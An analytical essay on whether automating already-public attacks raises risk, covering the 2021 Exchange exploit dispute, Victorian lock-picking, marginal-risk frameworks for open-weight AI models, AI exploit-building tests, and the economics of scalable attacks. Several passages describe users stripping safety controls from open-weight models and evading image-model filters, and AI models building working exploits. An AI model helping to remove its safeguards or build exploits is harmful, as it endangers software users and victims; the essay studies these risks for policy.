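# When automating an already-known attack changes the risk it poses

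## What the "already available" argument claims

The "already available" argument is a common defence of releasing tools that could help people do harm. Its supporters say that when an attack is already public, a tool that carries it out adds little risk, because attackers could get the same thing elsewhere. Security researchers make this argument when they publish code that breaks into software, and supporters of openly released AI make it about models that can write such code. Biologists make similar arguments when they debate whether to publish dangerous results. These disputes concern known attacks, meaning ways of causing harm that somebody has already publicly described or demonstrated. Most also concern automation, where software carries out steps that a person previously had to do.

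One such dispute broke out in March 2021. Microsoft had announced that a Chinese hacking group was breaking into companies' email through four flaws in Exchange, its mail server software, and had issued an update to repair them. About a week later Nguyen Jang, an independent security researcher, posted a program on the code-sharing site GitHub that combined two of the flaws to break into servers whose owners had not yet installed the update. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, took the program down within hours. A spokesperson told Vice that the program concerned "a recently disclosed vulnerability that is being actively exploited". Jang accepted the removal and said the aim had been to get people to install the update in time.

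Other researchers were angrier about the removal. At least ten organised hacking groups had already used the flaws, according to Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities*, and copies of Jang's program stayed up on GitHub's rival GitLab, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit* (2021). In *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community*, the security company Tenable called it foolish to think that the removal had put the code out of reach.

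### The argument in steps

With its premises written out, the argument is short:

1. The method is public.
2. Anyone who wants it can get it.
3. Therefore a tool that carries out the method adds no risk.

The weak point is the step from the second line to the third. The premises are about who can get hold of information, while the conclusion is about how much harm people will do. To connect them, the argument needs another premise, that everyone who would use the method can already carry it out as often, as cheaply and against as many targets as they could with the tool. The conclusion follows if that premise is true. Otherwise, the added risk may still be small, but showing that requires evidence about attackers, and a list of earlier publications is not enough.

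Careful versions of the argument include part of the missing premise. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a November proposal for assessing AI models before release, treats the added risk as minimal if a model merely replicates capabilities that are "already cheap and accessible elsewhere". Requiring a capability to be cheap is considerably stricter than requiring it to be public.

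The framework deals with open-weight models. An AI model's weights, or parameters, are the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Users can then remove the safety controls, retrain the model for a particular task and run it without a provider, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and can cut off a customer, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copies. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company wanted to test and strengthen its controls first.

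AI has also given the argument a newer form, in which an attacker doesn't need to look anything up. In June 2026, Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, wrote about whether software maintainers should keep giving special treatment to confidential reports of flaws. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) argues that attackers have little need to read such a report when it comes out, since they can ask their own AI model to find the flaw. By this reasoning, "public" information includes anything a widely available model can work out, even if nobody has published it. Valsorda adds that sorting real flaws from false alarms is still difficult, and thinks this is probably true for attackers as well as defenders.

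How soon a closed model's abilities become available in this way depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. So even if attackers will get an ability anyway, they may have to wait about half a year for it, and that delay may be long enough to matter.

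### From public information to an attack

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, for instance to run an intruder's commands. A proof of concept only shows that somebody can trigger the flaw, often by making the program crash. News reports called Jang's program a proof of concept, though it was somewhere between the two. It did not work as posted, but three researchers got it to work after some adjustments.

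A proof of concept can be far from a working exploit. In June 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested their models on 18 recently repaired flaws in the Firefox browser's code (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*). Claude Opus 4.8 could trigger 11 of the flaws but built working exploits for only two, even though the researchers gave it a proof of concept to start from. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, built working exploits for eight. The test targeted one component running outside the full browser, so even a working exploit there is some way from a break-in on somebody's computer.

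Flaws of this sort are called N-days. The public already knows about them and the vendor has usually patched them, but they are still open on machines that nobody has updated. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about.) The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and its installation on a given machine. It varies widely because some machines update themselves overnight, while others, such as medical devices, may have to wait for a maintenance window.

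The patch gap shows most clearly that information about a flaw can be public before an attack happens. By Xiao and colleagues' count, WannaCry, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. Information about the flaw was available throughout that time, but someone still had to write a working exploit, find vulnerable machines, deliver the exploit to them and avoid detection. Any of these can be the limiting step, the one that restricts how many attacks succeed regardless of changes to the others. Xiao and colleagues think that writing the exploit was historically the step with the greatest shortage of skilled people.

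Much of that skill was tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and which written instructions do not fully convey. Patrick Fussell, who heads the IBM team that simulates attacks on clients, describes in IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* how a less experienced attacker used to have to read a published technique closely, set up a test lab, work through the failures and practise. This took time, which defenders could use. Laboratory biology also depends on tacit knowledge, perhaps more strongly. A newcomer who exactly follows a complete published protocol may still end up with dead cells and not know why.

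Fussell believes that AI is narrowing the gap between knowing that a technique exists and being able to carry it out, and some anecdotes are consistent with this. Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains a piece of open-source web software, publicly proposed a fix for a flaw and within minutes saw probes for it in a live server's logs. Madhavapeddy's own AI agents could also find the exploit from a rough idea of the problem, according to *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026). A probe is only an attempt, and this is one maintainer's experience, but it suggests that for some flaws the delay between public information and attempted attack has nearly disappeared.

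Some publicly known flaws have not led to mass break-ins. In *can we stop with the vulnerability fear, uncertainty and doubt, please*, a December 2026 complaint about alarmist coverage of AI-discovered flaws, security researcher Shubham Shah (2026) listed several that attackers could exploit in principle but that are largely impractical for mass break-ins. Shah observed that the flaws that did lead to mass break-ins were easy to exploit and needed few special conditions. They included a pair of flaws in WordPress, the website software, which hackers began attacking within hours of the fix in July 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress vulnerabilities*. All of these flaws were equally public, so publicity cannot explain why only some led to mass break-ins.

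### Four meanings of "available"

Some of the confusion comes from the word itself. People who call an attack available may mean any of four things.

A method is *described in print* when someone has published an account from which a reader can learn that it exists and roughly how it works. Official notices about software flaws and scientific papers both provide this much.

An attack is *obtainable with effort* when a person with the right background and enough time could turn the account of it into something that works, or could find a half-working version and repair it. The copies of Jang's program on GitLab were available in this sense, but they were of little use to anyone who could not make the adjustments.

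An attack is *usable by a non-expert* when a person who does not understand the method can still get the result. Criminals have sold attacks in this form for years as exploit kits, which are packaged products or services that run exploits for paying customers. Hackers disparagingly call people who depend on programs that others wrote "script kiddies". In Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here*, Sergey Shykevich of the security company Check Point says that criminal AI services have widened this group: "You don't need to be a professional now."

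An attack is *usable on many targets* when attacking one more victim takes almost no extra money or effort. CyberStrikeAI, a free platform in which an AI system directs more than 100 attack tools, is meant to provide this kind of availability, according to Beauceron Security's *AI-powered attack kits go open source*. Investigators linked the platform to a campaign that breached hundreds of Fortinet firewalls, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attacker had used automated mass scanning to find vulnerable devices. The link alone doesn't show how many of those firewalls the attacker would have breached without the platform.

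These do not fall into a single order. A government team may be able to hit thousands of targets with software that no amateur could operate, while an amateur may have a simple tool that works on one victim at a time. The argument goes wrong when its first premise relies on "described in print" and its conclusion requires "usable cheaply on many targets". It is strongest when attackers could already do everything the new tool lets them do, with about as little skill and money.

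Availability also depends on the person. Before Jang posted anything, the Exchange attack was fully available to the groups already using it, but a small-time criminal who had read the news had only a description of it. Malwarebytes (2021), a security company that followed the episode, summarized one side's argument that since *some* attackers already had exploit code, defenders should have it too. That may be a good reason to give code to defenders, but it doesn't show how many other attackers still lacked it.

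### Baseline, marginal risk and uplift

A claim that a release adds risk needs a baseline, which is what attackers could do, and how much harm they would cause, without the release. Marginal risk is the expected harm that the release adds to that baseline. Expected harm is roughly the number of successful attacks times the damage each one does, averaged over the possible outcomes.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term in this way for AI models, comparing the risk of an open release with that of existing alternatives such as closed models or other technologies. The two comparisons can give different results for the same model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) adds that a closed model is a demanding baseline only if its safeguards hold. If users can easily get around them, an open release adds less risk than it seems to.

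Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a tool than with the resources they had before. Researchers can measure it by giving the tool to one group and withholding it from another. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that people often call studies of marginal risk "uplift studies", but it helps to distinguish the two. A tool might double the number of novices who complete a laboratory exercise, which is a large uplift, but cause no additional harm if those novices would fail at a later stage anyway. A tool that saves an expert only a little time per target may still let them do far more damage over a year of attacks.

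A material change is a change in expected harm large enough to matter, and it can happen without any change in public knowledge. Suppose 20 groups can carry out a published attack, and each breaks into 50 organisations a year, for a total of 1,000 break-ins. Somebody then releases a free tool based entirely on published information, and 200 less skilled groups use it to carry out 10 break-ins each per year. The annual total rises to 3,000. If those 200 groups download the tool but can't break into anything with it, the total stays at 1,000. Public knowledge can also grow without adding to harm, as when a researcher publishes a new flaw in a program that nobody runs any more.

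A release can also lower the total, making its marginal risk negative, if it leads enough organisations to patch early. During the Exchange dispute Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, argued that published exploit code can be the incentive organisations need to install a patch. CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate* reports that other analysts replied that some small organisations lack the resources to patch quickly, whatever the incentive, and that Matt Graeber of the security firm Red Canary urged researchers to keep exploit code private and publish defensive advice based on it.

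### Four views of what release does

There are four main views on such releases. Some people hold that releasing a known attack adds little, because the attackers who matter already have it or could soon build it. Others hold that lower cost and skill requirements change the threat even when the method is old, because more people can then attack more targets. A third view is that automating one step of an attack makes little difference while another step remains the bottleneck. The fourth is that release helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can use the tool to test their systems and to persuade slow organisations to patch.

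## The case that releasing a known attack adds little

The argument that publishing a known attack adds little risk is much older than computing. In 1851 Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American locksmith representing the lockmaker Day & Newell, came to London and opened two British locks that the public believed nobody could pick. One was Chubb & Son's "detector" lock, which most observers accepted he had opened within half an hour, though Chubb disputed this. The other was a padlock that Bramah & Co. had displayed for decades in its Piccadilly shop window, offering 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. Three arbitrators set the terms, and Hobbs worked on the lock alone for 51 hours over 16 days. Bramah protested against the arbitrators' decision but paid.

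*The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015), a history of the lock-picking contests, recounts that they caused some alarm. The Times worried that a taste for lock-picking would spread among people who should not be good at it, and some journalists left Hobbs's technique out of their reports so that burglars could not learn it.

Hobbs and Dodd replied in 1853 in the *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*. George Dodd compiled the text, Charles Tomlinson edited it, and Hobbs, who had his own locks to promote, corrected the proofs. "Rogues are very keen in their profession", they wrote, and already knew far more about it than a book could teach them. They compared the alarm to earlier complaints from timid readers that explaining how London's milk sellers adulterated their milk would teach others the trick. According to the treatise, the milkmen already knew it, and only their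 customers learned anything new. Owners of weak locks likewise deserved to know about the weakness, and open discussion would push locksmiths to invent better locks. Security researchers still circulate the passage, and a security lab at New York University has posted an excerpt from the treatise on its blog.

The claim about what thieves knew is doubtful. Churchill finds that Hobbs's technique was apparently new to British experts, who for decades had thought that only older methods could work. But according to a passage in Price's *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* (1856), the Encyclopaedia Britannica had explained the technique nearly twenty years before, and Hobbs had now taught it to every lock-picker in England who had "the requisite tools and fingers". Hardly anyone seems to have used the technique in its roughly two decades in print.

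But the expected crime wave did not come. Two years after the contests, the Wolverhampton Chronicle reported that no thief had yet committed a robbery by picking a Chubb lock. George Price, a safe-maker, asked around and found no case of a thief picking a good modern lock. A decade later he examined 36 recent safe-breakings and found that only two involved lock-picking. This evidence comes from a safe-maker and a newspaper in a lock-making town, so it may somewhat understate lock-picking, but the famous robberies of the period fit it. The thieves who stole bullion from the South-Eastern Railway in 1855 had copied the keys, and the gang that robbed a Cornhill jeweller in 1865 forced the safe rather than picking its lock.

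Hobbs and Dodd were right that publication would do little harm, but the reason was probably not that burglars already knew how to pick the locks. Whether or not they knew how, burglars had little use for a slow and difficult technique when they could get in with a crowbar. A tool that picked the locks for them would have changed little if they could already do it themselves, but a quick and simple one might have changed a great deal if they were leaving the locks alone because picking took too long.

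### The marginal risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes a modern version of the argument that is more careful about evidence. It deals with open-weight foundation models, which are large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks. It criticises the debate about these models because people kept showing that a model could help with something harmful without asking what it added beyond what was already available. For instance, an open language model can give accurate information about potential pandemic pathogens, but the same information is on the internet.

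Restricting a tool also affects people who use it for good purposes. If the harm would happen even without the tool, a restriction burdens those people without preventing the harm. The *International AI Safety Report* recommends looking at marginal risk so that interventions are proportionate to the risk.

After the paper came out, one reader took "marginal" to mean small and objected that a company that had lost $25 million to a deepfake of its finance chief would hardly agree that the risks were low. The authors replied that "marginal" meant additional. A release can therefore have a large marginal risk, and a technology can be very dangerous even when one more release of it adds almost no risk.

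The authors adapted the framework's six steps from threat modelling, the standard way of analysing attacks in computer security. They applied them to automated vulnerability detection, where software searches other software for flaws.

The analysis starts by *identifying the threat*, meaning who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. For flaw-finding, the possible attackers range from individual hackers to governments, which can afford tools and staff that a lone hacker cannot.

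The next factor is the *existing risk*, the harm that people can already do without open models. Attackers could automate the search for flaws long before language models existed. Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it fail, have been used for decades, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing defences, can also help. Attackers also have an advantage because they need only one usable flaw, while defenders must deal with all of them.

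Existing defences also limit the risk that a release adds. Organisations put several layers of protection around their systems, so that a flaw in one layer does not expose everything. They can run the same flaw-finding tools on their own software before attackers do, and many pay outsiders who report flaws.

The analysis then turns to *evidence of marginal risk*. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which a malicious user had successfully automated flaw-finding with an open model. Criminals were advertising tools that supposedly did this, but it was unclear whether those tools used open models. Kapoor and colleagues also doubted that keeping models closed would help much. They gave a short piece of code with a known flaw to ChatGPT, a closed model, and Llama 2, an open one, and both found the flaw. Programmers often ask for this kind of help, so the provider of a closed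 model would have trouble telling an attacker from an ordinary customer.

The authors made a similar point about scam emails in their exchange with readers. The text of such an email is often innocent, and only the link or attachment is malicious, so there is no good reason for a closed model to refuse to write it. One reader answered that the company running a closed model can see a customer's account and all their requests, and may notice a pattern that isn't visible in a single email. That objection is fair, so the comparison has to be with the whole closed service, including its monitoring.

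The fifth step is to assess the *ease of defending against new risks*, because defenders will also respond to a release. Researchers had already used language models to extend the reach of a popular fuzzer, and Google was using them to explain what malicious files do. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than outsiders.

The last step of the analysis is to state its uncertainty and assumptions. The authors assumed that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools, that they would spend money on using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers. On those assumptions, they judged the marginal risk of open models for finding flaws to be low.

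### Which risks had evidence behind them

Kapoor and colleagues also checked one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse against the six steps. Only the study of child sexual abuse material covered all six.

| Kind of misuse | Main gap in the study |
|---|---|
| Personalised scam emails | Whether the emails would get past existing filters and other protections |
| Malicious software | Evidence that open models had contributed to attacks, and a comparison with closed models or web searches |
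| Disinformation | Whether the cheaper text would persuade anyone, and what it would cost to distribute |
| Biological weapons | A comparison with information already on the internet |
| Voice-cloning scams | A proper comparison with closed models and other technology |
| Sexual images of adults made without consent | A comparison with closed models and older tools such as Photoshop |
| Child sexual abuse material | None |

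According to the paper, a gap did not make a study wrong, but it meant that the study could not show on its own that open models had increased the risk. This is not a finding that the risk is low, though supporters of open release sometimes treat it as one. A study of biological weapons that never compares a model with the internet provides little evidence either way about whether the model adds anything.

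For sexual images of real people made without their consent, the authors did the missing analysis themselves and concluded that open models posed considerable marginal risk. The attack was already known, since people had faked such images in Photoshop for years. But users could now adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and once someone had shared the adapted model, people with no special skill could use it. Many of these models run on an ordinary laptop or even a phone. Users easily got around the safety filters, and there had already been several incidents with real victims. The authors thought it was no longer feasible to stop the general models from spreading, though websites and police could still act against the adapted models and the images.

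The study of child sexual abuse material made its case in a similar way. As a baseline, it found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the material on the forums it examined. It then traced most of the computer-generated material to Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models, and explained how a surge of such images would strain existing defences by burdening moderators and taking up the limited time investigators have to look for real children.

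Kapoor and colleagues did not intend their six-step framework to settle whether to release a model. It provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, and it can't be used to assess risks that nobody has thought of yet.

### The argument since 2024

The finding on automated flaw-finding is already dated. The models in the 2024 test could spot a mistake in a few lines of code, whereas Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits in the Firefox test of June 2026. Building an exploit is a separate task from finding a flaw, and the authors had warned against grouping different cyber threats together. Still, their low estimate applied to the models and evidence of early 2024, so people who cite it for current models need to redo the later steps.

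Kapoor and coauthor Arvind Narayanan have since defended the broader position. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that the main approach to catastrophic risks should be resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They discussed flaw-finding again in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify unusual restrictions on companies.

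Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is again the fuzzer. Fuzzers had been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years, they write, in that no person could search on the same scale, and anyone could download them for free. Attackers could use them, but fuzzers became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders paid for much of their development and could test their own systems more deeply. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why language models that build on the same tools should call for extraordinary measures if society has already absorbed that change.

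Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers had the upper hand for a while during the earlier change, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk too, and they allow that restricting the most advanced models might help in the short run. Their position is weaker than the claim that release adds little, because they accept that new tools can do added harm for a time. They think strengthening the targets is the better response, because open models follow the best closed ones within months.

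The comparison with fuzzers holds only if defenders adopt the new tools at least as fast as attackers do. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the think tank IAPS, argues that defenders can't keep up, because attackers have stronger incentives to automate their work and fewer obstacles to doing so. It cites a UK government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every four months, down from eight. A hospital that takes weeks to install an update gets little protection from having access to the same tool as its attacker. But large software companies whose products are widely used may well keep their advantage, so both sides could be right about different targets.

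A further criticism is that small increases in risk can add up over many releases. The *International AI Safety Report* describes this as a "boiling frog" problem, in which each release looks acceptable because it adds only a little to what was available before, while the total risk keeps growing. If ten releases in a row each raised expected harm by 5%, the total would end up about 63% higher. The report proposes setting a limit on tolerable risk in advance and comparing the total with that limit.

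Companies that release open-weight models have also taken up the test. Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI co-wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which would base the amount of testing on how capable a model is compared with the best closed models. A model more capable than all of them would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only light checks. The developer would also have to assess what a well-resourced attacker could make the model do after retraining it, since the retrained model may be much more dangerous than the released one.

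The evidence that Kapoor and colleagues said was lacking is still scarce. According to the same framework, most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing alternatives, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it remains unclear how much risk open models add over closed ones.

### When the argument is valid

The "already available" argument rests on an unstated premise that the same people can already carry out the attack at a similar cost and on a similar scale. When that premise is true, the argument holds, because the same attackers go on making about as many attacks as before and expected harm stays about the same.

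Releasing a known attack does sometimes add little. Once copies of Nguyen Jang's Exchange program were on GitLab, another copy on GitHub gave almost nobody a new ability, because the program was the same, was still free, and still needed the same repairs. But it is easy to find cases where one of these conditions fails.

Automating a known attack can let new people use it. Someone who was good at Photoshop could fake a sexual image of a classmate long before image models existed, but an adapted open model gave that ability to many students who had never learned to edit a photograph.

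The argument that releasing a known attack adds little assumes that the attack takes about as much time and effort after the release as before. Hobbs showed that a sufficiently skilled person could open the Bramah padlock, but it took him 51 hours. The Standard, a London newspaper, said in 1865 that picking the best locks took longer than a burglar could safely count on. If somebody had then sold a device that let the same skilled burglars open the padlock in five minutes, it would have made burglaries worthwhile that had previously been too slow to attempt, even if everything in the device was already in print.

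By 2020, a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used face-swapping and other fairly simple techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. A person with editing software could have faked any one of them, but could not realistically have made them all.

When a condition fails, the argument no longer shows that the added risk is small, though it may be small anyway. Language models clearly made disinformation cheaper to write, but Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that propagandists also have to maintain convincing accounts and avoid moderators, which probably costs them far more than the writing does. Arguing that cheaper text adds little therefore requires evidence that distribution is the larger cost, and the existence of earlier propaganda isn't evidence of that.

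## The case that lower cost and skill change the threat

People who worry about the release of attack tools often accept that the tools contain nothing new. They argue that a tool can still raise risk, because a published attack does harm only when somebody carries it out, and the tool affects how many people can do that and how often. The security writer Bruce Schneier explains this in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (July 2026) by distinguishing skill from ability. For most of history, someone who could do a difficult thing had learned how to do it. Computers changed that, because a skilled person can write a program that gives other people the ability without the skill.

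Schneier gives the example of the hacker group L0pht, seven of whose members told a US Senate committee in 1998 that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. He thinks this was partly bravado, but such an attack would have required real skill at the time. Script kiddies needed very little skill, and as their tools became widespread, the number of potential attackers grew. Schneier argues that AI is speeding up this change because most current models can carry out attacks with little direction, though they still do better when skilled people use them.

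Schneier has been making parts of this argument for more than twenty years. In the *Introduction to the Second Edition* of *Secrets and Lies*, written in 2003, Schneier remarked that the attackers and their attacks were the same as in the first edition, but that the hacking tools had become more effective and efficient. *Class Breaks*, from January 2017, describes how one smart person works out how to attack a system, writes software that automates the attack, and passes it to people who could never have worked it out themselves.

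A class break is a flaw that opens every system of one type. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and a burglar has to start again on each new lock. A flaw in the design of a hotel's electronic locks may let an attacker make a card that opens every door, and if the attacker publishes the software, anyone can make the card. One reader of the essay objected that padlocks have class breaks too, since well-known methods work on whole families of them. The reader concluded that the real difference was automation, because a thief still has to attack padlocks one at a time.

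In the 2026 essay, Schneier also notes that doctors know how to poison people and engineers know how to bring down bridges, but they rarely do. He believes this is because their long training also teaches them a moral code. People who get the ability from a tool skip that training and may not belong to any profession whose rules they care about. If he is right, the new group of potential attackers could be larger than the old one and also contain a larger share of dangerous people.

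This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Training may simply put off impulsive people, as one of Schneier's readers suggested, and it does not stop everyone. In a forum discussion of the same idea under the post *If a little is good, is more better?*, a commenter pointed out that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out chemical attacks in the 1990s, had recruited many of its members from top universities. But Schneier's argument doesn't depend on the claim about morals. Even if novices are no worse than experts on average, when more people are able to carry out an attack, more of them will want to.

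### When a little is acceptable and a lot is not

The forum post responds to a common defence of releasing AI models. Defenders argue that universities already teach virology and nobody wants to close them, so a model's ability to teach it can't be a serious objection to releasing the model. The post replies that this assumes harms and benefits both grow in proportion to the number of people taught.

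Suppose instead that each person who learns biology contributes about the same amount to medicine, but one in 10,000 would use the knowledge to start a pandemic that kills everyone. With 100 students, the chance of disaster is about 1%. With 100,000, it is over 99.9%, and the disaster would wipe out all the benefits. Teaching a few people could then be a good idea even though teaching everyone would be a terrible one, because the total risk grows with the number of students even if the risk from each student stays the same.

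A reader doubted the mathematics, so the discussion turned to a simpler case. Each use of something has a 99% chance of doing 2 units of good and a 1% chance of causing a disaster that does 100 units of harm and cancels all the good done by the other uses. One use is worth 0.98 units on average. A thousand uses are worth about minus 100, because a disaster is almost certain. The expected total is highest at around 50 uses and turns negative at 125.

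The result holds only if a disaster cancels everything else, as a pandemic might but most computer crime doesn't. If ten times as many people use a hacking tool and do ten times as much good and harm with it, the ratio of good to harm stays the same. The post still shows that accepting something on a small scale doesn't commit anyone to accepting it on a large one. Anyone comparing the two scales has to say how the harms and benefits grow with the number of users, and the post adds that something harmful with a few users can become beneficial with many.

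### The expected-harm formula

To see how a tool changes the total, it helps to split expected harm into parts. For each group of attackers, multiply four numbers, then add up the results for all the groups:

Expected harm = sum over groups of (number able to attack × attempts each × chance of success × loss per success)

Researchers use similar formulas to estimate the risks of AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four terms. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) combines the first two into a total number of attempts and adds up the harm across types of attack. Knowledge isn't one of the four terms, so a new discovery increases harm only if it raises at least one of them. A tool built entirely from old discoveries can raise them too.

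Reducing the skill an attack takes mainly increases the number of people who can carry it out, though people who were already trying may also succeed more often. Lower cost mostly increases attempts, because the same budget pays for more of them. It can also bring in people who had the skill but didn't think the attack was worth the money. Greater scale also increases attempts, since one person can attack thousands of targets at once.

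Greater speed allows more attempts in a year and can also raise the chance that each one succeeds. An attack that is ready the day after a fix comes out will reach machines whose owners would have updated them within the month. None of these changes raises the loss per success by much, and the average loss may well fall, because cheaper attacks make it worthwhile to target victims who have less to lose.

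A tool can increase the number of people attempting an attack while lowering their average chance of success. Suppose only 100 experts can carry out an attack, and then somebody releases a tool that lets 5,000 novices try it, with a much lower chance of success.

| Group | People | Attempts each | Chance of success | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100 | 10 | 20% | 200 |
| Novices with the tool | 5,000 | 10 | 2% | 1,000 |
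| Both groups | 5,100 | 10 | about 2.4% | 1,200 |

If every success causes the same loss, harm rises sixfold. But the average success rate falls from 20% to about 2.4%, so a defender who judged the threat by the quality of a typical attack would think the threat had fallen. Even if the novices succeeded only 0.4% of the time, they would add 200 successes and double the original total.

The sixfold increase depends on two assumptions. The first is that a novice's successful attack does as much damage as an expert's. If it did only a tenth as much, total harm would rise by half.

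The other assumption is that each novice success hits a different victim. People who use the same tool tend to succeed and fail against the same targets. A reader of Schneier's essay argued that a huge increase in script kiddies therefore doesn't matter, because defences that keep out one of them will keep out all of them. That is too strong, since it doesn't help anyone whose defences fail, but the overlap in targets can still limit the harm. Suppose the 50,000 novice attempts are spread evenly over 10,000 companies, and the tool works on 2% of those companies. The novices still have 1,000 successes, but they break into the same 200 companies five times each. The later break-ins may do little further damage, so total harm could come closer to doubling than to rising sixfold.

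The formula also gives only an average. A hundred break-ins every year and a 1% chance in any year of 10,000 average out to the same number, but require different preparations. In *Class Breaks*, Schneier compares ordinary attacks to burglaries and house fires, which happen to a few homes at a time, and class breaks to floods, which hit the whole town or nobody. Insurers can handle both but have to treat them differently.

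To estimate the terms in the formula, Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of computer attack, from amateur phishing (tricking people with fake messages) to spying by governments. They compared a scenario in which attackers got no real benefit from AI with one in which they had full use of the best models of autumn 2025. Expected losses were higher with AI in seven of the nine cases. No single term was responsible across all the cases, and attempts per attacker was never the term that changed most.

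The largest increase was in amateur phishing, which fits the view that tools help the least skilled attackers most. But the other eight cases showed no clear relationship between attackers' skill and how much AI helped them. For ransomware, where criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, the model predicted that more attackers would target small companies and that the number targeting large ones would change little.

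These results are weak evidence about actual crime. Most of the estimates came from a language model role-playing various security experts. For one case, ransomware against small companies, nine human experts predicted much larger increases than the language model did, some more than ten times as large. In two other cases, expected losses fell, partly because the language model predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues call their numbers illustrative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

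AI companies have nevertheless built this view into their safety rules. Anterola and colleagues quote OpenAI's policy of April 2025, under which a model reaches the "High" level of cyber risk if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". One way a model can do this is by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and the rule does not require those operations to use a new method. Google DeepMind's rule refers to additional expected harm on a severe scale, which is closer to the formula.

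### Why cheap attacks reach ordinary people

Cost also affects which people are worth attacking. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research asked why most internet users escape harm in any given year even though most neglect basic precautions. If attackers always found the weakest point, nearly everyone would be a victim.

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, explained this by dividing attacks into two types. In a scalable attack, such as spam, reaching twice as many people costs much less than twice as much. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a report on Herley's talk, notes that an attacker who already has the equipment pays hardly any more to send 10 million phishing emails than 5 million. A targeted attack requires work on each victim, so reaching twice as many victims costs twice as much.

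Spam can reach far more people than an attack that requires manual work on each target. Herley took a documented spam campaign that had sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800, and assumed that it had only broken even. An attacker who spent an hour of minimum-wage work on each person could reach 386 people for the same money, roughly one for every 900,000 who got the spam.

To make up for a disadvantage of 900,000 to one, a targeted attacker has to succeed far more often or pick people who have far more to steal. A higher success rate alone is unlikely to be enough. In one experiment that Herley cites, personalised phishing worked on 72% of people and generic phishing on 16%, only a 4.5-fold improvement. The targeted attacker therefore looks for rich victims, and most people are safe from most targeted attacks because attacking them would be unprofitable.

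Automation removes the protection people have when attacking them costs more than it is likely to earn. An attack pays when the chance of success times the gain from a success exceeds the cost of trying. Suppose a criminal succeeds with one target in 50 and does $20 of work on each. A success has to bring in more than $1,000, so most people aren't worth attacking. If software cuts the cost of an attempt to two cents, any gain above $1 is enough. Almost everybody is then worth attacking, even though the method is the same and the victims are no easier to fool.

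Criminals also waste effort on people who will never pay. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) compares this problem to the false positives that make many detection technologies unworkable. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) calculates how much it limits attackers. If one person in 10,000 would be a profitable victim, and an attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed to break even, the attacker must find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among profitable victims than among other people. Signs that good are hard to find, so most profitable victims escape. But if attempts became a hundred times cheaper, the attacker would need only one success in 2,000, and a sign five times more common among profitable victims would be enough.

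Herley regards cost as the main limit on attackers and holds that an attack isn't scalable if it includes a step that nobody can fully automate. The examples in the 2016 paper include phishing that uses facts about the victim and guessing a password from the name of somebody's dog. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) also argues that a dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, but that finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

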